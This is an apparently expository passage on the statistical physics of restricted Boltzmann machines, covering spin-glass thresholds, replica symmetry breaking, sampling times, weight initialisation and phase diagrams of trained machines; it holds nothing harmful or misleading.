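In the paramagnetic phase every unit has an average of zero. A simple estimate of where this phase becomes unstable is too low by a factor of two when the layers are equal in size. Suppose a disturbance gives the visible units small averages x_i and the hidden units small averages y_a. The phase is unstable if the units can sustain these averages on their own. For small inputs a unit's average equals its input, which suggests the conditions x_i = Σ_a w_ia y_a and y_a = Σ_i w_ia x_i. These equations first have a nonzero solution when the largest singular value of the weight matrix W reaches 1, which happens at σ = 1/2 for equal layers.

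The obvious condition leaves out an echo. Hidden unit a responds to visible unit i, so y_a contains a part w_ia x_i that comes from unit i itself, and the sum wrongly feeds this part back to unit i as if it were independent support. David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer showed in 1977 how to subtract it. The total echo at unit i is x_i Σ_a w_ia², and in a large machine Σ_a w_ia² is very close to σ²r. The corrected conditions are

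(1 + σ²r) x = W y and (1 + σ²/r) y = Wᵀ x

They have a nonzero solution only if W has a singular value s with

s² = (1 + σ²r)(1 + σ²/r) = 1 + σ⁴ + σ²(r + 1/r)

Random matrix theory gives the largest singular value of W, which Decelle and colleagues use to describe the noise in a weight matrix:

s_max² = σ²(r + 1/r + 2)

The difference between the two is 1 + σ⁴ − 2σ², or (1 − σ²)². The largest singular value is therefore too small when σ < 1 and exactly large enough when σ = 1, whatever the ratio of the layer sizes.

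The largest singular value at the threshold is 2 for equal layers and slightly more for unequal ones. A single learned mode needs a strength of only 1 to order the machine, because its strength is spread over so many weights that Σ_a w_ia² is close to zero and there is almost no echo. Comparing the largest singular value of a random matrix with 1 would therefore predict order at weights far below the threshold.

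The same equations give the machine's response to a small bias. For equal layers, a bias pattern along the largest singular mode produces averages 1/(1 − σ)² times as large as the bias. This factor is 1.8 at σ = 0.25, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 100 at σ = 0.9. *Sampling from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that correlations in the one-layer model stay bounded in this way at every strength below 1.

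### The replica method

The singular-value argument locates the threshold but does not describe the phase beyond it. For that, physicists calculate the average of log Z over all draws of the weights. In a large machine nearly every draw gives the same log Z per unit, so the average also describes a single machine. Averaging Z itself is easy, but above the threshold a few rare draws with enormous values of Z dominate the result. The replica method obtains the average of the logarithm from averages of powers of Z:

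mean of log Z = limit, as n → 0, of (mean of Zⁿ − 1)/n

This holds because Zⁿ = exp(n log Z), which is close to 1 + n log Z when n is small. The calculation has five steps:

1. Treat n as a whole number. Zⁿ is then the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the machine, all with the same weights.
2. Average over the weights. Each weight appears in a factor exp(w_ia X), where X is the sum of v_i h_a over the copies. For a Gaussian weight with variance s², the average of this factor is exp(s²X²/2). The square X² contains the constant n and, for each pair of copies A and B, the product of v_i and h_a in copy A with v_i and h_a in copy B. The weights have disappeared, and the copies now interact.
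3. Add the exponents over all i and a. The products become overlaps, and the total is σ²√(N_v N_h) (n/2 + Σ q_v q_h). The sum runs over pairs of copies, and q_v and q_h are the overlaps of the pair's visible and hidden layers.
4. Let the machine grow. High overlaps raise the exponent, but fewer configurations have them. One set of overlaps strikes the best balance and accounts for nearly the whole sum.
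5. Assume a form for this set of overlaps, write the result as a formula in n, and let n go to zero.

The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, gives every pair of copies the same overlaps. The equations in step 4 then reduce to

q_v = mean of tanh²(σ √(r q_h) z) and q_h = mean of tanh²(σ √(q_v/r) z)

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. They have a direct reading. The frozen hidden units send each visible unit a fixed random input with variance σ²r q_h, the unit's average is tanh of that input, and q_v is the mean square of these averages. When the overlaps are small, tanh²(x) is close to x², so q_v ≈ σ²r q_h and q_h ≈ σ²q_v/r. Together these give q_v ≈ σ⁴q_v, so a small nonzero overlap can appear only when σ passes 1. The replica method thus finds the same threshold as the singular values, and beyond it q is nonzero while m remains zero.

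### Replica symmetry breaking

Replica symmetry cannot hold for very strong weights, because it gives a negative entropy. Hartnett and colleagues calculate that, under replica symmetry, the entropy per unit tends to −√(N_v N_h)/(πN), where N is the total number of units. For equal layers, this is about −0.16. The limit of strong weights corresponds to zero temperature, where entropy is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy configurations. There is always at least one such configuration, so the entropy cannot be negative.

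Giorgio Parisi solved the one-layer model in 1979 and 1980. Independent copies of a spin glass can settle in different valleys, so different pairs of copies can have different overlaps. Parisi divided the copies into blocks, with a larger overlap inside a block than between blocks, then divided each block in the same way, and so on. One round of division gives two overlaps, q_0 between blocks and q_1 inside them. When the number of copies, n, goes to zero, the block size becomes a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability that two copies have the smaller overlap, q_0. With infinitely many rounds, the overlaps form a continuous range, and the solution is a probability distribution over them.

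Just above the threshold, at σ = 1 + τ with τ small, two copies of a machine with equal layers have the largest possible overlap, τ, with probability 1 − 2τ. Otherwise their overlap is uniformly distributed between 0 and τ. At σ = 1.1, two copies share a valley about 80 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent of pairs have overlaps spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. These figures count a valley and its mirror image as one.

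To leading order in τ, the replica-symmetric equations for layers of unequal size give a largest overlap of 2τr/(1 + r) in the visible layer and 2τ/(1 + r) in the hidden layer. With 784 visible and 500 hidden units, these are 0.89τ and 1.11τ. The formula that Hartnett and colleagues give for unequal layers does not satisfy their own equations, because they dropped a term larger than the ones they kept. The dropped term is zero when the layers are the same size.

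Parisi's solution also arranges the valleys in a tree. The higher the overlap between two valleys, the shorter the distance between them. Among any three valleys, the two longest distances are always equal. This property is called ultrametricity, and family trees have it too, since two sisters are equally distant from a cousin. As the weights grow stronger, a valley splits into several, which then split again. The earlier two valleys separate, the farther apart they are.

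The replica method is not a proof, since it takes formulas derived for whole numbers n and sends n to zero. Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for the one-layer model in 2006, but a proof for two layers took another twenty years. *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* (2025) explains that the known proofs needed convexity, but the overlaps of the two layers enter as a product, which is not a convex function of the pair. The physicists' equations can also have several solutions, with no rule for choosing among them. Chen, Issa and Mourrat (2026), in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species spin glasses with centered Ising spins*, proved a formula that removes this ambiguity when there are no biases. With equal layers it reduces to the formula for a one-layer model, as the replica calculation had indicated. Boursier and Mourrat (2026), in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species Ising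 spin glasses with external fields*, then allowed for a constant bias in each layer. Ultrametricity is less firmly established, because the existing proofs first add a small perturbation to the energy.

### Simulations

Hartnett and colleagues checked the calculation on machines with 400 units in total. They tried 31 ways of dividing the units between the layers, from one eighth hidden to seven eighths hidden. For each division they drew 100 weight matrices and ran 100,000 iterations per matrix. An ordinary Gibbs chain would have stayed in one valley, so they used parallel tempering. This method runs copies of the machine side by side at different temperatures, here 20 of them between 0.1 and 4.0. Since temperature T has the same effect as dividing all weights by T, the copies covered values of σ from 10 down to 0.25. After each sweep, two copies at temperatures T and T′, with energies E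 and E′, may exchange their configurations with probability

min(1, exp((1/T − 1/T′)(E − E′)))

This rule leaves the Boltzmann distribution at each temperature unchanged. A configuration stuck in a valley at low temperature can move to a high temperature, become independent of the valley it started in, and return to low temperature in a different one.

The lowest energy that any configuration reaches, the ground-state energy, provides the sharpest test. For equal layers it must equal the one-layer value, which physicists know accurately: −0.7633 per unit when σ = 1. Hartnett and colleagues compared four estimates with it:

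| Method | Energy per unit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry | −0.798 | −4.5% |
| One round of symmetry breaking | −0.771 | −0.95% |
| Monte Carlo with parallel tempering | −0.749 | +1.9% |
| Graph partitioning | −0.743 | +2.6% |

A negative error means that the estimate is too low. The last method solves an equivalent problem, which is to split a random graph into two clusters with as few edges as possible between them. The graph's edges join two types of vertices, and each cluster must contain half the vertices of each type. If the two clusters correspond to the values +1 and −1, the number of cut edges is a constant plus a multiple of the machine's energy. Both numerical methods can miss the best configuration, which explains why their energies are too high. The true value lies between these energies and the one-step estimate, and one round of symmetry breaking removes about four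 fifths of the replica-symmetric error.

Two peaks in the distribution of overlaps do not by themselves show that a machine has many valleys. Hartnett and colleagues measure one positive and one negative peak at low temperature, and take this to show that replica symmetry is broken. Without biases, however, a plain ferromagnet with a single pair of mirror-image valleys also gives one positive and one negative peak.

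The triangle test has the same weakness. In a machine with 400 visible and 200 hidden units at T = 0.217, about 25 per cent of the triangles were equilateral and the rest were isosceles with a short base. This matches Parisi's solution, which gives one quarter equilateral triangles when the overlaps are spread continuously. But Hartnett and colleagues measure distance as (1 − q)/2, which keeps the sign of the overlap, so the machine with one hidden unit would give the same proportions. Its three samples come from one pair of mirror-image valleys. They all fall in the same valley with probability 1/4 and form an equilateral triangle. Otherwise two fall in one valley and one in the other, and the triangle is isosceles with a short base. If the distance used the absolute value of q instead, that machine would yield only equilateral triangles, while a spin glass would still yield both kinds.

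They also drew 150 samples from one machine with 500 units in each layer and sorted them by similarity. The table of distances showed a hierarchy of blocks at low temperatures but none in the paramagnetic phase. The hierarchy is better evidence because a single pair of valleys would give just two blocks.

### How long sampling takes

Most proofs about sampling concern the one-layer model and a sampler that redraws one randomly chosen unit at a time. The threshold in this model is again at strength 1. *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2026) gives a mixing time of order N log N updates, or log N sweeps, from any start and with any biases, when the strength is below 1/2. Du and colleagues cover every strength below 1 with simulated annealing, in which the chain starts with all couplings at zero and follows the distribution as the couplings grow in small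 steps, with order N log N updates at each step.

OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the plain sampler also mixes quickly at every strength below 1. Du and colleagues report that at exactly 1, the mixing time in OpenAI's result grows as N^(5/3) updates, apart from slowly growing factors. That is N^(2/3) sweeps, or roughly 120 for a machine with 1,284 units. Sampling at the threshold is slower than in the paramagnetic phase but still feasible.

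Sampling is not feasible far above the threshold. Sellke (2025), in *Exponentially Slow Mixing of the Low Temperature SK Model*, proved that for strong enough couplings the mixing time grows exponentially with N. The proof uses gapped configurations, in which flipping almost any one spin raises the energy by at least a fixed amount. The configurations that differ from a gapped one in a certain small fraction of the spins form a shell around it, and their energies are all higher by an amount proportional to N. With strong couplings, the shell is exponentially less probable than the gapped configuration itself, and a chain that starts inside must pass through the shell to leave.

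Physicists had long expected slower growth, about exp(N^(1/3)), which is roughly 50,000 for 1,284 units if the unknown constants are ignored. Sellke suggests that both estimates can be right. Gapped configurations are exponentially rare, so a chain with a random start would probably never meet one and would follow the slower growth. This case is more relevant to training an RBM, where chains start at random or at data, and ten sweeps per update would still be too few.

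None of these theorems covers Gibbs sampling that alternates between two layers. When the layers are the same size, the two models have the same threshold and free energy, so similar behaviour is likely but not proved.

### What the threshold means for initial weights

The condition σ = 1 means that each weight has a standard deviation of 1/(N_v N_h)^(1/4). For 784 visible and 500 hidden units, this is 0.040 in plus-or-minus-1 units and four times as much, 0.16, in 0/1 units. The usual starting value of 0.01 is far below both.

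Some deep-learning software uses a different default, which Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2010 for feed-forward networks. It sets the variance of each weight to 2/(N_v + N_h), so that

σ² = 2√(N_v N_h)/(N_v + N_h)

The right-hand side never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 when the layers have the same size. The reason is simple. The inputs of the visible and hidden units have variances σ²r and σ²/r. Glorot's rule sets the arithmetic mean of the two to 1, while the spin-glass threshold sets their geometric mean to 1, and a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic one. For the 784-by-500 machine the possible starting points compare as follows:

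| Initial weights | Standard deviation in plus-or-minus-1 units | σ | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in 0/1 units | 0.0025 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Glorot in 0/1 units | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 in plus-or-minus-1 units | 0.0100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Glorot in plus-or-minus-1 units | 0.0395 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Spin-glass threshold | 0.0400 | 1 | 2.01 |

With the first three choices, the machine starts deep in the paramagnetic phase, where a few sweeps should be enough, so any glassy behaviour that appears later must come from training. Glorot's rule in plus-or-minus-1 units is a poor choice for an RBM, because the machine starts almost exactly at the threshold. If it behaves like the one-layer model there, ten sweeps per update are too few from the first update.

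The exact shape of the weight distribution hardly matters. Hartnett and colleagues cite a proof that independent weights with the same mean and variance give the same behaviour, so the threshold also holds for the uniform version of Glorot's rule. Machine size matters more, because the critical standard deviation falls as the layers grow. With 10,000 units in each layer, each taking the value plus or minus 1, it is 0.01, so the customary starting value would put the machine at the threshold.

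Biases raise the threshold. A unit with a strong bias responds less to changes in its input, so stronger weights are needed before the units can freeze one another. A machine with 0/1 units and no biases gains biases when it is rewritten in plus-or-minus-1 units. At a weight of 0.16, these biases are random, with standard deviations of about 0.9 in the visible layer and 1.1 in the hidden layer. The figure of 0.16 is exact only if the machine's original biases cancel them. Otherwise, the spin glass begins at somewhat larger weights.

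The threshold applies only to independent weights, so the spread of a trained machine's weights is not enough to determine its phase. For example, Tosh's slow ferromagnet with 100 units in each layer has weights of ±0.17 in plus-or-minus-1 units, and the threshold for independent weights in a machine of that size is 0.10. Judged by the spread of its weights, this ferromagnet would have σ = 1.7 and be misclassified as a spin glass.

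## A machine with a few learned patterns and random noise

Training adds patterns from the data to the random starting weights, so a trained machine is neither purely random nor purely ordered. Decelle and colleagues modelled this mixture by writing the weight matrix as a few singular modes plus noise:

w_ia = Σ_α w_α u_iα g_aα + n_ia

Mode α has strength w_α and unit-length patterns u and g over the visible and hidden units. The noise n_ia is the random weight matrix of the previous section, with strength σ. The components of the patterns are also independent random numbers, drawn from a distribution that one can choose. The units take the values plus and minus 1, there are no biases, and the number of modes stays fixed as the layers grow. The model takes this form because most singular values of trained machines form a bulk like that of a random matrix, while a few larger ones lie above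 it.

### The equations for m and q

The replica calculation works as it does for the random machine, except that each mode adds one magnetisation per layer. Take a single mode of strength w. Let U be a component of its visible pattern multiplied by √N_v, and G a component of its hidden pattern multiplied by √N_h, so that both have mean zero and mean square 1. With r = √(N_h/N_v) and z a standard Gaussian variable, the equations are

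m_v = mean of U tanh(w r m_h U + σ√(r q_h) z)

m_h = mean of G tanh((w/r) m_v G + σ√(q_v/r) z)

q_v = mean of tanh²(w r m_h U + σ√(r q_h) z)

q_h = mean of tanh²((w/r) m_v G + σ√(q_v/r) z)

The expression inside the first tanh is the total input to a visible unit. The first part comes from the learned pattern. If the hidden layer aligns with its pattern to a degree m_h, it pushes each visible unit in the direction of that unit's component U. The second part is the frozen random input from the noise, as in the random machine. The overlap is again the mean square of the units' averages, and the magnetisation is the mean of those averages, each multiplied by the unit's U. The hidden layer follows the same rules with r replaced by 1/r. With several modes, the pattern part becomes a sum over them.

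### The three boundaries

With m_v = m_h = 0, these are the equations of the random machine, so the spin-glass phase still begins at σ = 1. To find out when a mode orders the machine, suppose that m_v and m_h are very small. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², whose mean is 1 − q_v in the visible layer, so the first two equations become

m_v = w r (1 − q_v) m_h and m_h = (w/r)(1 − q_h) m_v

Substituting one into the other leaves a nonzero solution only if

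(1 − q_v)(1 − q_h) w² = 1

In the paramagnetic phase both overlaps are zero, and the condition is w = 1 at any noise strength below 1. In the spin-glass phase the overlaps are positive, and the mode must be stronger because units that the noise has already frozen respond less to the pattern.

With equal layers and σ = 1.5, the overlap equation q = mean of tanh²(1.5√q z) has the solution q = 0.353, because a Gaussian input with standard deviation 1.5 × √0.353 = 0.89 gives a mean tanh² of 0.353. The strength of a mode must then exceed 1/(1 − 0.353) = 1.55 before the units align with it. In a machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden ±1 units, σ = 1.5 corresponds to random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

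Reading w off a real weight matrix takes some care. Decelle and colleagues place each mode in the spectrum at its own strength, but noise pushes the measured singular value s higher. Random matrix theory gives

s² = (w² + σ²r)(w² + σ²/r)/w²

for w above σ, while a mode weaker than σ disappears into the bulk. At w = 1 the formula reduces to (1 + σ²r)(1 + σ²/r), which is the instability condition that the echo correction gave for the random machine, so the two calculations agree. With equal layers and σ = 0.5, a mode at the threshold shows up as a singular value of 1.25, not 1. With σ = 1.5, the mode of strength 1.55 appears at 3.00, almost exactly at the edge of the bulk.

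### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

These equations assume replica symmetry, which fails in the spin-glass phase. J. R. L. de Almeida and David Thouless worked out in 1978 where it fails in the one-layer model, and the boundary they found is now the de Almeida–Thouless line. Decelle and colleagues derived the two-layer version, which requires

1/σ² > √(A_v A_h)

where A_v is the mean of (1 − tanh²)² over the inputs to the visible units and A_h is the same mean for the hidden units.

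To derive the condition, suppose the averages of the visible units change slightly and at random. The change passes through the noise weights to the inputs of the hidden units. Each hidden unit responds with slope 1 − tanh², so the variance of the change is multiplied by A_h on this passage and by A_v on the way back. The weights contribute further factors of σ²/r and σ²r, so one round trip multiplies the variance by σ⁴A_vA_h. If this product exceeds 1, even a tiny change grows until the units have rearranged, so a single valley with a single overlap cannot consistently describe the machine.

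For equal layers, σ = 1.5 and Gaussian pattern components, the equations give:

| Mode strength w | Overlap q | Magnetisation m | Growth of the variance per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1.71 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The boundary at 1.55 lies on the unstable side, and the replica-symmetric solution can be trusted only above 1.71. The boundary also lies on that side at every other σ above 1, because m is zero on the boundary and the machine is still an ordinary spin glass.

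For the one-layer model, Gérard Toulouse argued in 1980 that full replica symmetry breaking puts the boundary where the pattern is exactly as strong as the noise. If two equal layers behave the same way, the mode takes hold at w = 1.5 rather than at the replica-symmetric value of 1.55. The discrepancy is small here but grows to 25 per cent for very strong noise, where the replica-symmetric boundary approaches w = 1.25σ. Under the same assumption, the machine would be in a mixed state between w = 1.5 and 1.71, partly aligned with its pattern but still divided into many disordered valleys. A nonzero magnetisation therefore does not rule out glassy trapping.

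Decelle and colleagues left this region aside because they expected useful machines to operate above the line. They describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient because they could not rule out every other kind of instability.

### When several modes are active at once

A machine that aligned with only one pattern could produce just two kinds of sample, the pattern and its mirror image. Whether a machine can align with several patterns at once depends on how the patterns' components are distributed.

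If the components of U are Gaussian, only one mode can be active. The relation m_v = w r (1 − q_v) m_h then holds exactly, not just for small magnetisations, so every active mode must satisfy (1 − q_v)(1 − q_h)w² = 1. Two modes of different strength cannot both do so. If a weaker mode is active, the left-hand side exceeds 1 for any stronger mode, which grows and replaces it.

For other distributions the relation has the same form, but an active mode has its own overlaps, which differ from q_v and q_h. The difference depends on the kurtosis, the mean fourth power of U, which is 3 for a Gaussian. When the kurtosis is high, a pattern has large components on some units and very small ones on most, so the mode freezes the units where it is strong and leaves the others free to follow a second mode. When the kurtosis is low, the mode acts about equally on all units and leaves few free to follow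 another.

A pattern whose components are zero on a fraction 1 − ρ of the units and ±1/√ρ on the rest makes this easy to calculate, because its kurtosis is 1/ρ. Suppose the layers are equal, there is no noise, and one mode of strength 1.5 is active. Each unit that it acts on then has an average of magnitude t, where t = tanh(1.5t), so t = 0.859. The overlap over all units is ρt², and a second mode can grow once its strength exceeds 1/(1 − ρt²):

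| Components of the patterns | Kurtosis | Strength at which a second mode grows |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 on every unit | 1 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 1.5 |
| Nonzero on one unit in ten | 10 | 1.08 |

In the last case, much weaker modes join the first. In the first case, the weaker mode's valley survives beside a stronger mode's valley, even though it holds a negligible share of the probability in a large machine. A sampler can get stuck in such a valley even when the machine has no noise. Decelle and colleagues found that for ρ below one third, a valley aligned with a single mode is never stable when other modes are close enough in strength.

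If K modes are active together and there are no biases, reversing the sign of any one of them gives another equally probable valley, so there are 2^K valleys in total. Biases shift these valleys and remove some of them. The remaining valleys can cover data that fall into many clusters.

### Hopfield networks

The idea that weights store patterns comes from John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory, a single layer of plus-or-minus-1 units with couplings between all pairs. An RBM whose hidden units are Gaussian is mathematically the same model. Integrating over hidden units of unit variance gives

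p(v) ∝ exp(½ Σ_a (Σ_i w_ia v_i)²)

Expanding the square shows that visible units i and j interact with strength Σ_a w_ia w_ja, which is Hopfield's rule for storing patterns. Each hidden unit stores one pattern, its own column of weights. *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues, 2011) set out this equivalence, and *On the mapping between Hopfield networks and Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) extended it to Hopfield networks with correlated patterns.

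A Hopfield network storing random patterns fails to retrieve them once their number exceeds about 0.14 times the number of units, and beyond that the network is a spin glass. The patterns themselves cause the disorder here, because the units in a configuration that matches one pattern also receive small random inputs from all the others. Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues tested this limit on machines with 1,000 visible units and 50 to 200 hidden ones, starting each run with the visible units set to one pattern. The visible units kept that pattern with up to about 140 hidden units at low temperature and up to about 60 at an intermediate temperature, as the theory of Hopfield networks predicts.

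They concluded that an RBM should have at most 0.14 N_v hidden units, since a larger machine would overfit. For 784-pixel digits, the limit would be about 110. The conclusion does not carry over to trained machines, whose weights are not random. Roussel and colleagues trained machines with 200 hidden units on two digits, and these still produced good samples.

With Gaussian hidden units, rotating the patterns among themselves leaves Σ_a w_ia w_ja unchanged, so machines with quite different hidden patterns can define the same distribution. Decelle and Furtlehner explain that training therefore recovers only the subspace that the patterns span, not the patterns themselves. One machine may represent a data point with a single strongly active hidden unit, while a rotated version may represent the same point with weak activity in all of them. We therefore cannot determine the phase from the hidden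 activity when the units are Gaussian. With other hidden units, the rotation changes the distribution, and the hidden activity is more informative.

### The compositional phase

An image of a digit combines many small strokes, and a machine that stores whole images would need one hidden unit per image. Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, asked when a machine can build each configuration from several stored parts instead. Their machines have random weights, most of them zero. Each weight is ±1/√N_v with probability p and 0 otherwise. Visible units take the values 0 and 1. A hidden unit is silent unless its input exceeds a threshold θ, above which its activity grows in proportion to the input.

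At low temperature, the replica method gives three phases:

- In the ferromagnetic phase, one hidden unit is strongly active and the visible units follow its weights, as in a Hopfield network that retrieves one pattern.
- In the spin-glass phase, all hidden units are weakly active and none dominates.
- In the compositional phase, L hidden units are strongly active, where L is much larger than 1 and much smaller than N_h. For small p, L is proportional to 1/p.

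Too many hidden units cause a spin-glass phase for the same reason as in the Hopfield network. Each hidden unit that a configuration does not strongly activate still receives a small random input from the visible units and sends a small random input back. The total variance of this crosstalk grows with the number of hidden units, until the patterns can no longer keep the visible units aligned with them.

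Low thresholds make the crosstalk worse. If the random input to such a hidden unit has standard deviation s, the unit's mean squared activity is proportional to the mean of (z − θ/s)², where z is a standard Gaussian variable and cases with z below θ/s count as zero. This mean is 0.5 when θ = 0, 0.075 when θ = s and 0.006 when θ = 2s. A higher threshold therefore lets a machine have many more hidden units before it becomes a spin glass, and Tubiana and Monasson found that this limit can be made arbitrarily large.

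When weights are dense, hidden units compete for the same visible units, and a visible unit that already follows one hidden unit can barely respond to another. In *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019) expanded the probability of the hidden layer in powers of the weights and found that this competition appears as an inhibition between each pair of hidden units. Its strength depends on how many visible units the pair shares. Two hidden units share about 1 per cent of the visible units if 10 per cent of the weights are nonzero, and all of them if every weight is nonzero. In the dense case, the inhibition leaves either one strongly active hidden unit, as in the ferromagnetic phase, or weak activity in all of them.

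This is close to the kurtosis condition, since a column in which a fraction p of the weights are nonzero and equal in size has kurtosis 1/p. However, Decelle and colleagues combine singular modes, each of which may involve all hidden units, while Tubiana and Monasson combine the features of individual hidden units.

The biases of the visible units must also be large enough in magnitude, whether positive or negative, to avoid the spin-glass phase. If their magnitude is too large, the machine enters the ferromagnetic phase instead.

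Tubiana and Monasson compared the theory with a machine with 400 hidden units that they trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. When the machine generated a digit, typically about 240 hidden units were silent and about 20 were strongly active. The fraction p of weights that differed appreciably from zero fell to about 0.1 during training, although the training rule did not impose sparsity. They then trained about a hundred machines with penalties that forced different degrees of sparsity. The number of strongly active units rose as 1/p, as predicted. The magnetisations agreed with the theory only after Tubiana and Monasson accounted for pixels at the edge of the image having fewer connections than those in the centre.

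A chain can leave a valley in this phase more easily than one in a Hopfield network. It can swap one active hidden unit for another, which takes little energy, and pass from one digit to another through ambiguous shapes. Even so, Tubiana and Monasson found that plain Gibbs sampling mixed poorly in the trained machines, which behave like cold magnets, with about 0.1 bits of randomness per pixel. To measure averages, they used parallel tempering with ten copies.

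Training does not always lead to this phase. On artificial protein sequences of 27 amino acids, Tubiana and colleagues found that without a sparsity penalty the weights stayed dense and many hidden units were weakly active. Adding the penalty made the weights sparse with little loss of likelihood on test sequences. They note that the same penalty makes the fit much worse when the data cluster around a few prototypes. Sparsity is thus sufficient but not necessary for a compositional machine, and weights with suitable correlations might also produce one.

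### The predicted path of training

The starting point in practice is small random weights, deep in the paramagnetic phase. There the equations of learning are simple. With plus-or-minus-1 units and small weights, the average of hidden unit a for a data point v is roughly Σ_j w_ja v_j, so the data average of v_i h_a is Σ_j C_ij w_ja, where C_ij is the mean of v_i v_j over the data. The model average is roughly w_ia. The gradient is therefore

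dw_ia/dt = Σ_j C_ij w_ja − w_ia

A mode grows at a rate proportional to V − 1, where V is the variance of the data along the mode's visible pattern, and shrinks if V is below 1. Independent units have V = 1 in every direction, so the machine first learns the directions in which V is above 1, which are the leading principal components. With few examples, chance alone can produce such directions. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) gives measured variances of up to 4 for independent variables when there are as many examples as variables.

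As a mode grows, the machine's variance along it rises as 1/(1 − w²). If the machine responded linearly, training would stop when this equalled the data's variance V, at w² = 1 − 1/V, so w would stay below 1 for any finite V. For V = 10, w would be 0.95, and for V = 100 it would be 0.995. If the data form separate clusters, V grows with the number of visible units, and training raises w to 1, where the linear approximation fails and the machine enters the ferromagnetic phase.

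From there, Decelle and colleagues use ensemble-averaged equations to track the strengths and directions of the modes, the biases and the noise. They draw the pattern components from a Laplace distribution, whose kurtosis of 6 allows modes to combine. As weaker modes become active, they push the stronger ones higher, and the number of valleys roughly doubles with each new mode. Learning stops when each cluster of data corresponds to a valley with the same magnetisation and overlap.

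The noise has its own equation:

dσ²/dt = σ²(q_model − q_data)

Here q_model is the overlap of the hidden units in the machine's own valleys, and q_data is the mean square of their averages when the visible units are fixed to a data point. At the start of training, q_model is zero and q_data is slightly positive, so the noise shrinks. The predicted path therefore goes from the paramagnetic phase to the ferromagnetic phase without passing through the spin-glass phase.

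Decelle and colleagues first tested this on 10,000 artificial samples from 20 clusters in a 15-dimensional subspace. The machine had 1,000 visible and 500 hidden units, and contrastive divergence used five sweeps per update. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, which corresponds to σ = 0.03. The singular values followed the predicted curves, except that the weaker modes pushed the strongest ones slightly higher than expected. The machine crossed into the ferromagnetic phase, then slowed down and stayed near the boundary. It also had some valleys that matched no cluster.

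The MNIST experiment used 10,000 images and 100 hidden units. After one pass through the data, the leading modes closely resembled the principal components of the images, and the machine again moved from the paramagnetic to the ferromagnetic region of the phase diagram. But more modes became active than in the artificial case, the computed valleys became less reliable, and some spurious valleys remained after training. The suggested remedy is a smaller or gradually decreasing learning rate.

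The test is limited evidence against a spin glass. The singular values and noise strength of the trained weights determine the machine's path through the phase diagram, and the theory determines the boundaries. A machine whose weights violate the assumptions of the ensemble could therefore appear in the ferromagnetic region and still have disordered valleys. Excluding this would require measuring overlaps between independently sampled configurations.

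### How far the ensemble resembles a trained machine

The assumption of independent pattern components did not fit the trained machines well. The kurtosis stayed close to the Gaussian value in some runs, but in others, including on MNIST, it rose by up to 3 in one layer. Such a rise would favour combinations of modes. The biases also had sizeable components outside the learned modes, which the theory neglects. Decelle and colleagues suspect that these components, particularly those of the hidden units, help real machines cover the data better than their equations do.

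Other kinds of structure can change the phase diagram. In the ensemble, the two layers order together because m_v and m_h are proportional near the boundary. *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (2026) studied machines whose weight matrix consists of blocks of identical columns. The partition function of these machines can be computed exactly. As the temperature falls, they go through two ferromagnetic transitions, one for each layer. Three sampling methods detected the transition at the higher temperature, but one of them missed the one at the lower temperature and gave wrong samples in the cold phase.

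The assumption of a fixed number of modes causes the most difficulty late in training. When Decelle and Furtlehner trained a machine with 500 hidden units on MNIST at a very low learning rate, its samples first resembled single modes, then combinations of modes, and finally digits. New modes kept emerging from the bulk throughout training. Eventually they made up a sizeable fraction of all the modes, and there was no longer a clear division between a few patterns and the noise. Decelle and Furtlehner could not tell whether such a machine is in an ordinary spin-glass phase, is in some other disordered phase, or is simply overfitting its data.

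## Machines trained on scarce or noisy examples

A trained machine learns its weights from data, and scarce or noisy examples add disorder of their own. Physicists study this disorder with the replica method, in which the replicas may be copies of either the units or the weights.

When the replicas are copies of the units, as in the calculations for random weights, replica symmetry breaking means that the machine has many valleys and is hard to sample. When they are copies of the weights, their overlap measures how similar two machines trained on the same examples are, and replica symmetry breaking means that training has many unrelated solutions.

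A machine's weights can be glassy even when its units are not. A machine with one ±1 hidden unit could have N weights equal to +β/√N or −β/√N, where β measures their strength. The signs don't affect how fast the machine mixes, and because the weights are this small, its crossing time stays bounded as N grows at fixed β. Training could therefore have a huge number of unrelated solutions, all easy to sample.

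### Noisy copies of one pattern

Fachechi, Agliari and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental operating regimes, hyper-parameter fine-tuning and glassiness*, used copies of the units in a machine with trained weights. The machine has ±1 visible units, Gaussian hidden units and no biases. Every example is a copy of a single pattern with each entry flipped with probability f. With c = 1 − 2f, two examples have an overlap of c². A machine that learns these data correctly has one valley around the pattern and one around its mirror image, so any other valley is spurious.

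Training follows the likelihood gradient with two additions. Weight decay subtracts (N_v/b) w_ia from the gradient, so a larger b means weaker regularisation. Random noise is also added to the weights, with its strength set by a training temperature T. After long training, the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution at temperature T, with the average loss plus the decay penalty as the energy. The theory assumes the number of examples M is very large, so it covers noisy data better than scarce data. Its control parameters are b, T, c and the ratio of the layer sizes.

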